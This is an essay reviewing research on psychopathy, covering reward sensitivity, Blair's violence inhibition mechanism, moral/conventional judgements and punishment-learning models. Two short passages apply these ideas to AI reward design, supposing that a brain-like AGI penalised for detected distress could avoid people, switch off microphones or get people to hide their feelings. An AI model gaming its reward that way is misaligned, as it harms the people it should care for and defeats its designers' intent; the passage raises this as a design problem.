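In 2014, Pujara and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic and 23 non-psychopathic prisoners as they won or lost a dollar. Responses in the ventral striatum were similar in the two groups. Among the psychopathic men, however, higher PCL-R totals correlated with a larger difference between the responses to winning and losing (r = .74). There was no such correlation among the other prisoners.

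*Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* cites this result alongside evidence of heightened sensitivity to reward, but the result comes mostly from responses to losses. The men with the highest scores had the largest drop in activity after losing a dollar, while scores were only weakly related to activity after wins alone (r = .23). On its face, this suggests that losses affected these men more than they affected other psychopathic men, which neither excessive approach nor low fear predicts. The correlation also depends on differences of a few points among men who had all passed the cut-off, and two raters could easily disagree by that much.

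Researchers also disagree about which part of psychopathy goes with a strong reward response. Buckholtz's 2010 study linked it to impulsive antisociality. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, Geurts and colleagues did the same, whereas the researchers on the Wisconsin prison study attributed their result mainly to interpersonal and emotional traits. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* reports that the earlier Geurts study had only 14 psychopathic offenders and 20 non-offenders. If small samples differ on which set of traits goes with the response, it may not be a stable feature of either.

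Other studies did not find the expected response. *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* predicted more blood flow in the striatum of people with stronger psychopathic traits but did not find it. The researchers concluded that such people may keep taking risks as the returns fall because they evaluate feedback badly or have weaker control, and that the evidence for greater reward sensitivity "requires further scrutiny". *Sex Moderates Reward- and Loss-Related Neural Correlates of Triarchic-Model Traits*, a study of 158 people, found that reward responses relate to psychopathic traits differently in men and women. Direct evidence about dopamine is also mixed. *Born this way?* cites a study in which people with antisocial personalities had less sensitive dopamine receptors, and suggests that researchers may be measuring correlates of aggression and impulsivity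 rather than of psychopathy.

*A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* reports one of the larger recent tests, which used Gray's theory directly. Researchers in New Zealand recruited 250 people, partly through advertisements for those who were charming, were good at conning others or had criminal convictions. They excluded 19 whose answers to a personality questionnaire looked unreliable. In one task, participants chose between two doors. One choice won 50 cents and the other lost 25, and scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response to the outcome. The recordings were usable for 210 of the remaining 231 people. After correction for multiple tests, the brain response was not significantly related to any of the four psychopathy factors. An unplanned analysis even suggested that people with poor impulse control responded less to reward.

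The doors task measures how the brain reacts to an outcome. In the dopamine study, Buckholtz found no relation at that stage either, only while people were waiting for a chance to win. The New Zealand study is therefore evidence against a general excess of reward sensitivity, but it leaves open whether impulsive people want rewards unusually strongly beforehand. On a questionnaire, however, bold people reported the strongest approach tendencies, so the questionnaire and the brain measure evidently capture different things.

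The evidence from brain-imaging tasks of all kinds is no more consistent. Dugre (2025), in *Mapping the psychopathic brain*, combined scans from 27 comparisons of psychopathic and other people, with 609 cases and 699 controls, and from 19 studies that correlated brain activity with psychopathic traits. No single region stood out, although the scattered findings fell within a common network. Many of the tasks offered no reward, so the analysis might have missed an overactive reward region. The result still weakens the case that one overactive region explains psychopathy.

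### Pleasure in treating people badly

How people respond to money and drugs reveals little about why someone would humiliate a colleague or drop a friend. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) asked 505 adults online, and then 110 young men in London, mostly students, what they enjoy in their dealings with others. Participants rated statements such as "I enjoy treating others fairly" and "I enjoy embarrassing others", and completed a self-report scale of psychopathic traits. The table gives the correlations with total psychopathy scores.

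| Source of enjoyment | Online adults | London men |
|---|---|---|
| Being cruel to people or using them | .70 | .58 |
| Being kind and fair | −.45 | −.19 (not significant) |
| Frequent sex | .20 | .41 |
| Being admired | .05 | .12 |
| Socialising in groups | .08 | .08 |

The first correlation is very large for this field, but part of it comes from overlap between the questionnaires. A person who admits to being callous on one will probably admit to enjoying callous behaviour on the other. The correlations show that people with stronger psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than others do. Some of these people could still enjoy kindness more than cruelty, so the correlations do not quite support Foulkes and colleagues' description of the pattern as "inverted", by which they mean that cruelty seems to be enjoyable and kindness does not.

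The source of the pleasure is also unclear. Some people may enjoy another person's pain, while others enjoy the feeling of power and would be just as happy to get it without hurting anyone. The questionnaire combines cruelty with using people for gain, so it cannot separate these motives.

The London men also did two computer tasks in which quick responses earned points, marked with a pound sign in one task and Facebook's "Like" symbol in the other. Psychopathic traits were unrelated to speed in either task, so the results don't support the idea that money is unusually attractive to people with these traits. This is a weak test because everyone received £10 regardless of score. Men with more manipulative traits were somewhat faster for Likes relative to pounds (r = .27 to .30), and Foulkes and colleagues suspect that approval is useful to people who manipulate others. Byrnes has suggested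 that a drive to feel liked or admired is essentially absent in some psychopaths. In the survey, people with strong psychopathic traits enjoyed admiration about as much as others on average, though Byrnes's suggestion could still be true of a few individuals.

### Impulsive crime and missing guilt

This account depends on the balance between selfish and social rewards. Let s be the weight a person gives to his own gain and w the weight he gives to another person's feelings. If an act brings him 30 points and costs the victim 40, its value to him is 30s − 40w. He refrains if both weights are 1, but acts if either s doubles or w halves, so we cannot tell from a harmful choice alone whether he is unusually greedy or unusually unconcerned. If he enjoyed cruelty, w would be negative, and he would hurt people even with nothing to gain, which no increase in greed could produce.

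The weights may also affect each other. In an experiment reported in *Moral transgressions corrupt neural representations of value* (2017), people could earn money by causing pain to themselves or to someone else. Most demanded more money to hurt the other person than themselves, and those who showed this preference most strongly had a weaker response in the dorsal striatum to profit from harming others. A strong reward response to stolen money could therefore result from not caring about the victim. Caring about people also doesn't seem to require a weak interest in money. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (Vanova, Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues, 2025) reports that among 20 healthy adults who completed Foulkes's questionnaire, those who most enjoyed being kind also won more of the monetary rewards.

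The account implies that a programmer could include the right social drive in a reward function and still make it too weak. A fixed penalty for harming people would stop a system from harming them for a modest gain, but a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty.

Excessive approach explains impulsive crime better than a lack of guilt does. Someone who feels no guilt may still have no wish to rob a shop. A strong desire for immediate rewards supplies the motive, and it also explains why reckless offending so often goes with drug abuse. The evidence for the theory is also strongest for impulsive offending, in the link with impulsive antisociality reported in 2010 and in the convictions of impatient men.

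But strong desire cannot explain why guilt is absent after the crime. Buckholtz compares psychopathic people's decisions with those of compulsive overeaters and people who abuse drugs, but many overeaters and drug users bitterly regret what they have done. Once the robber has spent the money, the gain no longer competes with his feelings about the victim. If he had always given those feelings normal weight, he should now feel terrible. A robber who still feels nothing is like the man who will not work to avoid a loss even when no prize is on offer, and his indifference must come from giving little weight to other people.

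## The moral and conventional rules test and the violence inhibition mechanism

In the early 1990s, James Blair proposed that people with psychopathy may give little weight to others because other people's distress has never bothered them. He started from the observation that in several social species, an animal losing a fight displays submission and the winner stops attacking. A beaten dog, for example, may roll over and bare its throat. Blair suggested that humans have a similar brake, the violence inhibition mechanism (VIM), which responds to crying and to frightened or sad faces, and that people with psychopathy lack it.

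### How a victim's crying could teach right and wrong

Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006) describe the proposed mechanism in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*. A distress cue arouses the body, draws attention and activates the brainstem's threat response, which usually makes a person freeze. This should happen whether or not there is a fight, so a child who falls over and cries should also trigger the mechanism.

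As in Blair's later account, the victim's crying then works as a punishment. If a boy's sister cries whenever he grabs her toy, just thinking about grabbing it will soon upset him.

Blair derived guilt, empathy and moral judgement from this one mechanism. The boy feels guilty when he remembers making his sister cry, because the memory upsets him as the crying did. He becomes capable of empathy when the mere idea of suffering upsets him, so he feels bad when he hears that a friend is in hospital. He also comes to think that grabbing is wrong whatever the rules are, because his sister's tears would be just as unpleasant if his father had told him he could have the toy.

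Lykken's low-fear theory also relies on conditioning, but in his theory the punishment comes from the father. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, object that there is no evidence that children learn morality through punishment. They cite research suggesting that children learn it best when they see and think about what has happened to the victim. Much of this learning seems to happen with teachers and playmates rather than parents.

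Having the punishment come from the victim instead of the father explains how fearless people can be kind, which was a problem for Lykken's theory. A fearless girl who can't stand to hear others cry would still learn not to hurt them. A boy with normal fear but no VIM would behave well only when he thought someone might catch him.

### A test for four-year-olds

Blair needed a way to tell whether someone thinks hitting is wrong in itself or wrong only because a rule forbids it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had devised one in the 1970s. He doubted the view of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading authorities on moral development, that young children understand all wrong acts as things that adults forbid and punish.

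According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel's task presents children with short stories about familiar misdeeds. Some are moral transgressions, such as hitting, which harm someone or violate their rights. Others are conventional transgressions, such as talking in class, which only break a rule that keeps things orderly. The children say whether each act is wrong and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school.

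Most children distinguish moral from conventional transgressions by their fourth birthday. They say that talking is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts. Judith Smetana showed that this distinction depends heavily on the victim by using stories about an invented misdeed called "dool". People treated dool as a moral transgression when the child who did it made another child cry, but as a conventional one when the teacher told the child off.

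Blair also gave the task to children with autism. These children often have trouble working out what other people think, but they drew the distinction normally. This fits the VIM well, because a child who finds crying unpleasant can learn from it without understanding the victim's thoughts.

### Twenty offenders and the rules of a school

Someone without a VIM could judge acts only by the rules, so a teacher's permission should make hitting seem as acceptable to them as talking. In 1995 Blair reported giving the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of whom had been charged with murder or manslaughter. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopathic participants as patients in psychiatric hospitals. The table gives a simplified version of the most important answers.

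| Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it? | Hitting a child | Talking in class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary children and adults | No | Yes |
| What a missing VIM should produce | Yes | Yes |
| Blair's psychopathic offenders | No | No |

The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopathic offenders failed to separate the two kinds of act, as Blair had predicted, but their mistake was the opposite of the expected one. They treated conventional rules as if they were moral, tending to say that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

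The offenders in Blair's study were too strict about acts like double-parking, not too lenient about violence, but discussions of the experiment often overlook this. The philosopher Neil Levy, for example, argued in 2007 that psychopaths deserve less blame than other people because, to them, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the result correctly and calls the account built on it "highly controversial".

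Blair's explanation was that the psychopathic offenders wanted to be released and were trying to show that they had learned to respect rules. Since they could not tell which rules other people regard as binding under all circumstances, they condemned everything. This explanation has some merit. Someone trying to deceive the interviewer who knew the normal answer would have given it, and the other ten offenders answered normally even though they presumably wanted to make a good impression too.

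Still, an offender could understand the distinction and think that strict answers sound better. Blair also came up with the explanation after seeing the result. The psychopathic offenders' answers would have counted as support for the VIM whether they said that hitting was fine with permission or that it was still wrong. The experiment also had only ten people in each group, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, with a d of about 1.3.

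The philosopher David Shoemaker also objects that moral transgressions in these stories are usually more serious than conventional ones. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker used moral and conventional acts that children considered equally serious, ordinary children stopped distinguishing between them. If answers depend on seriousness, an offender who exaggerates how bad everything is will also say that permission makes no difference, even if he has no moral deficit. Blair and colleagues maintain that people always distinguish the two kinds of act when they judge whether permission matters and give their reasons, even if they find a conventional act more serious than a moral one. Fitton and Dowker presented their finding at a conference in 2002, and settling the disagreement would require a larger study.

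In 1997 Blair reported similar results in children with psychopathic tendencies, whom he compared with other children who had emotional and behavioural problems. This strengthens his case a little, because a schoolchild has less reason than a detained killer to impress an interviewer.

### Taking away the strict answer

If Blair's explanation is correct, psychopathic offenders should do badly on a version of the task in which condemning everything brings no advantage. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made such a version and gave it to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Its forced-choice format limited how far people could shape their answers to look good, and it focused on whether an act would be wrong if no authority forbade it.

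Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' performance, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. I think the trait results need repeating before anyone relies on them, because checking several groups of traits is likely to turn up a link by chance.

With 109 participants, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .27, so it could have missed a weak link with psychopathy, but probably not a failure as broad as Blair's results suggested. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

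A defender of Blair could reply that a prisoner might pass the test by remembering what other people say about hitting, without finding it repugnant. That is quite possible, but Blair's own participants failed even though they could have done the same.

### Distress, disgust and rules

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepted that feelings matter to moral judgement but doubted that a reaction to distress is enough to explain it. An earthquake makes people cry, so the VIM should make earthquakes unpleasant to think about, yet nobody thinks an earthquake has done wrong. Nichols concluded that people also need learned rules about what is forbidden. Blair and colleagues answer that people call a harmful event wrong, rather than merely bad, when they believe someone intended it. If they are right, the VIM alone cannot produce the idea of wrongness, because recognising an intention requires some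 understanding of other minds.

Nichols also argued that any strong feeling can make a rule seem independent of authority. In one of his stories, a dinner guest spits into his glass of water and drinks it. The story mentioned no victim, but people tended to think this would be wrong even if the hosts had said anyone could do it. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly, however, 71 per cent said it had affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were also more likely to think the hosts' permission made no difference, so harm seems to matter more than Nichols thought.

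The theory could also be tested using moral reactions to disgusting acts. Blair and colleagues suggested that these reactions might be normal in psychopathic people, because disgust depends on brain regions that seemed to work normally in psychopathy. If so, psychopathic people should care less than others about harm but just as much about purity.

### Twenty-three studies of moral judgement

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) has data relevant to this prediction from six studies in which people rated how much various concerns affect their moral judgements. Psychopathy correlated −.26 with concern about harm, −.17 with concern about fairness and −.15 with concern about purity. The correlation with harm was the strongest, as Blair would expect, but it was not significantly stronger than the others, and psychopathy was also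 associated with less concern about purity.

Their main analysis covered 23 studies and 4,376 people. It did not include Turiel's task, so it does not directly test Blair's 1995 result. Some of the studies used dilemmas in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. Others used tests based on Kohlberg's work, in which people decide, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and are scored on the reasons they give.

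Psychopathy correlated .14 with unusual or less advanced answers, which is as weak as its link with poor response inhibition. The true correlation may be lower, since it was .18 in published samples and .03 in unpublished ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the Kohlberg tests alone, the correlation was .10, which was not statistically significant.

The dilemmas also allow a more specific test of the VIM. In one, you can divert a runaway train by flipping a switch, so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, you have to push a man off a bridge to stop the train. Most people are more reluctant to push, and an aversion to hurting others would explain why. If people with psychopathy lack that aversion, their answers should differ most from other people's in dilemmas that involve hurting someone with their own hands. But psychopathy correlated no more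 strongly with answers to these dilemmas (.06) than with answers to the less personal ones (.09).

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* defends theories like Blair's by arguing that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and were never meant to isolate what people think about causing distress. This is a fair objection to the train dilemma, which doesn't describe the victims' faces or voices. It is harder to apply to Turiel's stories about hitting and hair-pulling, which Blair chose to test his theory.

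Knowing what society condemns is also different from condemning it oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others in both judgments. If their personal standards do differ, some psychopathic people may give the expected answer about hitting without caring much whether it is true.

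### Bodies that do not react to tears

The VIM is mainly a theory about a feeling, so measuring the body's reaction to other people's distress tests it more directly than asking about school rules. In a second study from 1997, Blair and colleagues measured offenders' skin conductance while they looked at pictures of people in distress, threatening pictures and neutral pictures. The psychopathic offenders sweated less than the other offenders in response to the distress pictures, but about as much in response to the threatening and neutral ones.

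This experiment is the best evidence for the VIM. If the deficit were weak fear, the reaction to the threatening pictures should have been reduced too, and the attention theory doesn't easily explain why people looking straight at a crying face reacted so little. But other researchers have found weak reactions to threat in callous men, most clearly in the twelve studies that Kozhuharova and colleagues combined. So the deficit may extend beyond distress, even if it did not in this experiment.

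Blair and Morton report that psychopathic people did well on complex tests of understanding other minds, although distress cues did not arouse them. The theory predicts this combination, since a person can know that someone is upset without being upset by it. When an interviewer asked one psychopathic sex offender why he had felt no empathy for his victims, he said he knew they were frightened, but he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant. His answer fits the VIM, but it fits the low-fear theory at least as well, since someone who isn't bothered by his own fear has little reason to be bothered by anyone else's.

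### Frightened and sad faces

Many more studies have tested whether psychopathic people can recognise distress in a face. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* summarises two meta-analyses. Abigail Marsh and Blair found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising sadness and especially fear. However, psychopathic antisocial people did no worse than other antisocial people, so the deficit may have more to do with antisocial behaviour than with psychopathy. Wilson, Juodis and Porter looked at psychopathy itself and found weak deficits for fear and sadness, but also for happiness, which is not a sign of distress.

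Individual studies disagree even more. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* reviewed 33 studies, of which 13 linked psychopathy to lower accuracy in recognizing facial emotions. These emotions included anger, happiness and disgust as well as fear and sadness.

Two studies of teenagers with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour, came closer to what Blair would predict. In *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents*, boys with strong psychopathic traits were worse than other boys with the disorder at recognising sadness (r = .37), fear (r = .34) and surprise (r = .31). In *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects*, girls with such traits had trouble only with sadness (r = .53). Judging from the reported statistics, this comparison involved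 only about 30 girls, so it could easily have missed a problem with fear.

Low general ability might explain some of these results, because naming expressions partly tests vocabulary and reasoning. IQ did not explain the girls' difficulty with sadness, but *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* cites work that attributes broader deficits largely to general mental ability. It also mentions a university study in which people with strong psychopathic traits recognised fear better than others did.

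Asking people to name an expression is a poor test of whether they mind seeing it. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports that recognising other people's expressions has only a weak or inconsistent link with sharing their feelings. Its link with understanding their points of view is small but more reliable, based on 38 studies and 13,082 people. Recognition tests therefore seem to measure mostly the kind of understanding that Blair thought psychopathic people had.

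Poor recognition of distress could still contribute to callousness in another way. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* suggests that it may hinder the development of concern for others. A boy with a normal aversion to distress cannot learn from his sister's if he doesn't notice that she is upset. Levy, reviewing Blair's 2005 book *The Psychopath*, notes that psychopathic people can judge emotions normally from photographs of the eyes alone, so their perception may depend on where they look.

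### Turning away from suffering

The essential component in the VIM account is an innate aversion to other people's distress. This explains the robber's lack of remorse better than the earlier theories do. He feels nothing when he describes his victim's face because distressed faces have never been unpleasant to him. The theory explains less about why he gambles or fails to learn from his own losses, which is partly why Blair later replaced it with a broader account.

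But a person can dislike the sight of suffering without wanting to relieve it. A man who finds his mother's crying unbearable might comfort her, or he might stop visiting the nursing home. Both end the unpleasant experience, and staying away is often easier. The mechanism usually makes a person freeze, which is useful for stopping an attack but gives nobody a reason to help rather than stay away.

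Blair's account of learning answers part of this objection. Once the thought of hitting has become unpleasant, a man cannot escape the feeling by closing his eyes while he hits someone. This answer works less well for harm at a distance. An official who signs an order may never see the people it hurts, so signing may never be paired with their distress. The answer also does not apply to people who have done no harm and could walk past someone in trouble.

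A programmer who copied the VIM into a brain-like AGI would face the same problem. If the reward function penalised the system whenever its cameras and microphones picked up signs of distress, the system could reduce the penalty by treating people well. But it could also reduce the penalty by avoiding people, switching off a microphone or getting people to hide their feelings. To prevent this, the penalty would have to depend on what the system believes about people's suffering, including suffering it cannot see or hear.

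Royzman and colleagues suggest a different innate component, a prohibition on harming people, which they compare to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. It concerns what a person does rather than what he sees, so he could not satisfy it by looking away. But he could obey it completely and still let a stranger drown, because it doesn't require him to help.

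## The number-learning game and the integrated emotion systems model

Blair's violence inhibition mechanism does not explain why psychopathic offenders also learn poorly from their own losses, as they did in Newman's card game. In the early 2000s, Blair and his colleagues studied this problem with a task that involved no victims. He developed the integrated emotion systems (IES) model to explain both the poor learning and the callousness.

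### Eight numbers with different prices

Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested 19 people with psychopathy and 21 without it, classified using the PCL-R. Participants saw one number at a time and decided whether to press a button. They had to learn by trial and error which four of the eight numbers won points and which four lost points. Pressing for a winning number earned 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, depending on the number, and pressing for a losing number lost the same amounts. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* describes the task as ten rounds, each showing every number once.

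Someone who pressed every time would finish with nothing, because the gains and losses cancel out. Someone who knew every number's value from the start would win 41,010 points, and someone who knew only to avoid the two numbers with the largest losses would still win 34,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning about the large losses.

The psychopathic participants pressed for losing numbers more often than the comparison group did. The size of the gains affected both groups, so the psychopathic participants evidently cared about points. But the size of the losses affected only the comparison group. The psychopathic participants were not reliably less likely to press for a number that lost them 2,000 points than for one that lost them a single point.

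This last result is more informative than the extra errors. Someone who liked pressing the button, or who wanted the wins unusually badly, would make more errors on all the losing numbers but should still be more careful with those that carried larger losses. The result counts against the theory of excessive approach. It does not count against Lykken's or Newman's theory, because a person who barely minds losses, or barely notices them, would also treat large and small ones alike. With groups of about 20, though, an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is about the same size in both.

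A standard rule from learning theory shows how weak learning from losses could produce such errors. After each press, the player adjusts the number's value, V, by a fraction of his surprise:

new V = V + α(r − V).

Here r is the result of the press, and r − V is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the player expected. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The table shows what two players expect from pressing the number that loses 2,000 points, if both start at V = 0.

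| Times pressed | Fast learner (α = 0.5) | Slow learner (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,000 | −200 |
| 2 | −1,500 | −380 |
| 3 | −1,750 | −542 |
| 5 | −1,938 | −819 |

After losing 2,000 points five times, the slow learner still expects to lose only about 800. But a low learning rate doesn't quite reproduce the 2004 result, because it shrinks all expected losses in the same proportion. The slow learner should still find the 2,000-point number worse than the 700-point one, but the gap would be smaller, and random variation in choices could hide it in a group of 19.

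*The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes a simulation of psychopathic offenders' performance. A model with weakened links between stimuli and punishment made the same kinds of choices as the offenders, so weak learning from punishment would be enough to cause the errors, although other faults might cause them too. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Newman and Kosson's older finding that prisoners learned normally when they could only lose money. A low learning rate for losses should have hurt their performance there as well.

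### One learning problem instead of two

The VIM responds only to distress, so a faulty VIM would not explain trouble learning that a certain number loses points. If people with psychopathy are bad at learning both this and that hitting is wrong, they may have two separate faults, or a single fault in something that both kinds of learning require. Blair proposed a single fault in stimulus-reinforcement learning, which means learning that a thing or an act is good or bad from what it is paired with. In the game, the number is paired with a loss, and in the playground, hitting is paired with another child's crying. On this view, the VIM is a special case of stimulus-reinforcement learning in which the punishment is someone else's distress.

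*The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) assigns the steps to different parts of the brain. Suppose a boy pushes a girl off a swing and she cries. His temporal cortex represents what he did, and his amygdala links this representation to the unpleasantness of her crying. The next time he thinks of pushing her, the thought activates the amygdala, which sends the ventromedial prefrontal cortex an expectation that something bad will follow. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds this expectation while other brain systems choose between pushing her and waiting for a turn.

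Blair calls moral reasoning about acts that harm others "care-based morality," and on his account it needs both the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. If the amygdala failed, the boy would never learn to feel that pushing is bad. If the prefrontal cortex failed, he might learn the feeling but make little use of it when choosing what to do.

The amygdala also sends signals back to the cortex, which makes emotional things stand out. Most people recognise an emotional word such as "murder" as a real word faster than they do a neutral one. Blair cites three studies in which psychopathic people showed no such difference. Like Lykken's supporters, he can therefore say that weak emotion causes the narrow attention Newman described, but this does not explain the findings with neutral words and colours.

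### When a winning choice stops winning

In the model, the prefrontal cortex also detects when an old expectation no longer holds. Psychologists test this with response reversal tasks, in which a choice that used to win starts to lose. Newman's card game is a slow version, because the odds worsen gradually.

Children with psychopathic tendencies did badly in the card game but coped with a task in which the winning object suddenly stopped winning altogether. Adults with psychopathy had trouble with both. Blair's group then varied how obvious the change was, and the children struggled only as it became harder to see. They could learn when the signal was stronger, so their learning mechanism seems to be less sensitive than normal in childhood rather than broken. The impairment may get worse by adulthood. Blair suggests that the orbital frontal cortex may develop poorly without normal input from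 the amygdala, or that years of drug abuse may damage it. Both regions could also be abnormal for separate genetic reasons.

Blair uses poor reversal learning to explain angry violence. A man who keeps doing what no longer works will often be frustrated, and frustration makes people lash out. Blair attributes planned violence, such as mugging, to never having learned to dislike hurting people.

In a 2006 experiment, psychopathic adults learned which of two objects was the better choice as well as other people did, and had difficulty only after the researchers switched which one was better. Blair's model, however, seems to predict difficulty from the start. One possible explanation is that people can learn to choose between two objects from wins alone, whereas in the number game they have to learn from losses when not to press the button.

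### Four older explanations and the difference from low fear

Blair (2005) reviews four earlier models in *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, then sets out the IES. He checks each model against the findings on psychopathy and against what neuroscientists know in general about attention, emotion and the frontal lobes. The table shows, in simplified form, how each model and the IES would explain an offender's behaviour.

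| Model | Why he presses for a losing number | Why he hurts people |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal lobe dysfunction | He can't hold back the press | He can't hold back the blow |
| Response modulation | He is intent on winning and misses the losses | He is intent on his goal and misses the distress |
| Low fear | Losing doesn't frighten him | Threats of punishment never taught him not to |
| VIM | No explanation | Distress doesn't bother him |
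| IES | The loss doesn't attach to the number | The distress doesn't attach to the act |

The frontal lobe model has the least support as a general account, because psychopathic people do badly on tests of planning and control mainly when the tests involve emotion. The low-fear theory is much closer to the IES. Both rely on conditioning and predict weak sweating before a shock, so the results of Hare's countdowns and Patrick's startle experiment fit either.

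They differ over whether a child learns from the punishing father or from the victim, and conditioning theory gives Blair a further argument for the victim. Conditioning attaches a bad feeling to whatever best predicts the punishment. Suppose a father hits his son for stealing but catches only a few of the thefts. The pain always comes from the father but rarely follows a theft, so the boy learns to fear his father rather than to dislike stealing. Children learn more reliably from a victim's distress, because it follows nearly every time one child hits another, whether or not an adult is watching.

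The theories also predict different behavior just after a punishment. If a man did not mind losing, or did not notice that he had lost, the loss should have little effect on his next choice. But *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate in Youths* (2011) cites evidence that people with psychopathic traits do change their response immediately after a punished error. They seem to have trouble forming a lasting expectation from many such errors. This is some of the best evidence for the IES over its rivals, because it separates reacting to a punishment from learning what to expect next time.

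Blair thinks the weakness is largely inherited, citing a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genetic differences accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in callous-unemotional traits at ages seven and nine. He doubts that abuse is the basic cause, because abuse tends to strengthen the amygdala's response to threats rather than weaken it. In his account, poverty matters mainly because it gives a callous boy more reason to rob people than he would have if his family were rich.

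### Brain scans of callous teenagers

Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, point out that psychopathy is an adult condition, but that callous-unemotional traits identify children at higher risk of it. Two studies from 2008 and 2009 scanned children with these traits while they looked at fearful faces. Their amygdalas responded less than those of other children. Their amygdala activity was also less closely linked to activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, as the IES would predict if the amygdala were passing on too little information.

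In the 2011 study that described their reactions to punished errors, researchers also scanned 15 healthy teenagers and 15 with a disruptive behaviour disorder and strong psychopathic traits while they were learning. As an example of the second kind, the researchers describe "Meghan", a bright and charming 14-year-old who had shoplifted, taken her parents' car and threatened her little sister with a knife. The teenagers played a simpler version of the number game, in which four drawings won 100 points and four lost 100.

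In the first round both groups were guessing, and they pressed for more than three of the four losing drawings. In later rounds the healthy teenagers made only 0.05 such errors per round, while the callous teenagers made 1.15. Prediction errors are largest in the first round, because the players don't yet know what to expect. During that round the callous teenagers had weaker responses than the healthy ones in the orbitofrontal cortex and the caudate, part of the striatum.

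These results support a learning problem but fit the details of the IES less well. The amygdala was less active in the callous teenagers throughout the game. If it were failing at the moment of learning, the difference should have been larger in the first round than later, but it was not. The orbitofrontal cortex responded less when they won points but about normally when they lost, the reverse of what the 2004 experiment would suggest. The researchers propose that weak prediction errors in the orbitofrontal cortex and caudate slow down learning in the amygdala, which keeps the model but moves the fault to an earlier step. The comparison also cannot show that callousness was responsible, because ten of the 15 callous teenagers had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and all of them had serious behaviour problems.

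### Weak learning from punishment in larger groups

*Conduct disorder is associated with heightened action initiation and reduced learning* (Pauli, Brazil and colleagues, 2025) reported a far larger test of passive avoidance, in 1,418 young people from 11 European countries, 676 of whom had conduct disorder. A computational model estimated each person's separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and how readily they acted regardless of the results. Those with conduct disorder learned less from punishment but about normally from reward, as Blair had found in 19 adults.

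They were also readier to act whatever the outcome. Someone with this habit would press for many losing numbers even if he learned perfectly well, so experimenters who only counted errors probably lumped the habit together with poor learning. Pauli and colleagues found both problems at once. However, many young people with conduct disorder are not especially callous.

The study of 108 adults who played a game with rewards and painful shocks gives a more direct link to callousness. PsyPost reports that people with stronger affective traits, such as a lack of empathy, were less influenced by punishment, especially pain, while their learning from reward was largely intact. Manipulative people responded well to painful punishment but seemed unmotivated by rewards. One objection to the IES is that a successful swindler must have learned from his failures what makes victims suspicious. This finding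 helps with that objection, because perhaps swindlers learn from punishment quite well. But if so, a single learning deficit would explain only part of even Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which combines manipulation with callousness.

*Altered Neural Responses to Punishment Learning in Conduct Disorder* (Elster, Pauli and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neural basis of the problem in 75 young people with conduct disorder and 99 without it. Participants chose between pairs of patterns that won or lost money with different probabilities. The researchers examined the amygdala, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and three other areas they expected to be involved in learning. The groups differed only in the insula, a region involved in unpleasant bodily feelings, and only when learning from punishment.

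This supports a specific problem with punishment but places it outside the two regions Blair emphasises. In Blair's defence, the conduct disorder group was only moderately more callous than the comparison group (d of about 0.6), so an amygdala problem confined to the most callous children might not show up. Elster and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of earlier scans, which don't settle the matter. One found weak prefrontal and insula responses in young people with conduct problems. The other, which also covered adults, found no reliable differences in the regions involved in reward and punishment.

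### Scans of adults

The evidence from adults looked promising when Blair wrote in 2007. Scans had shown weak amygdala responses in psychopathic people when they remembered emotional words and when they learned to expect pain. But at least one later conditioning experiment found stronger amygdala responses in psychopathic participants, and when Dugre combined scans from many kinds of task in 2025, no single region stood out.

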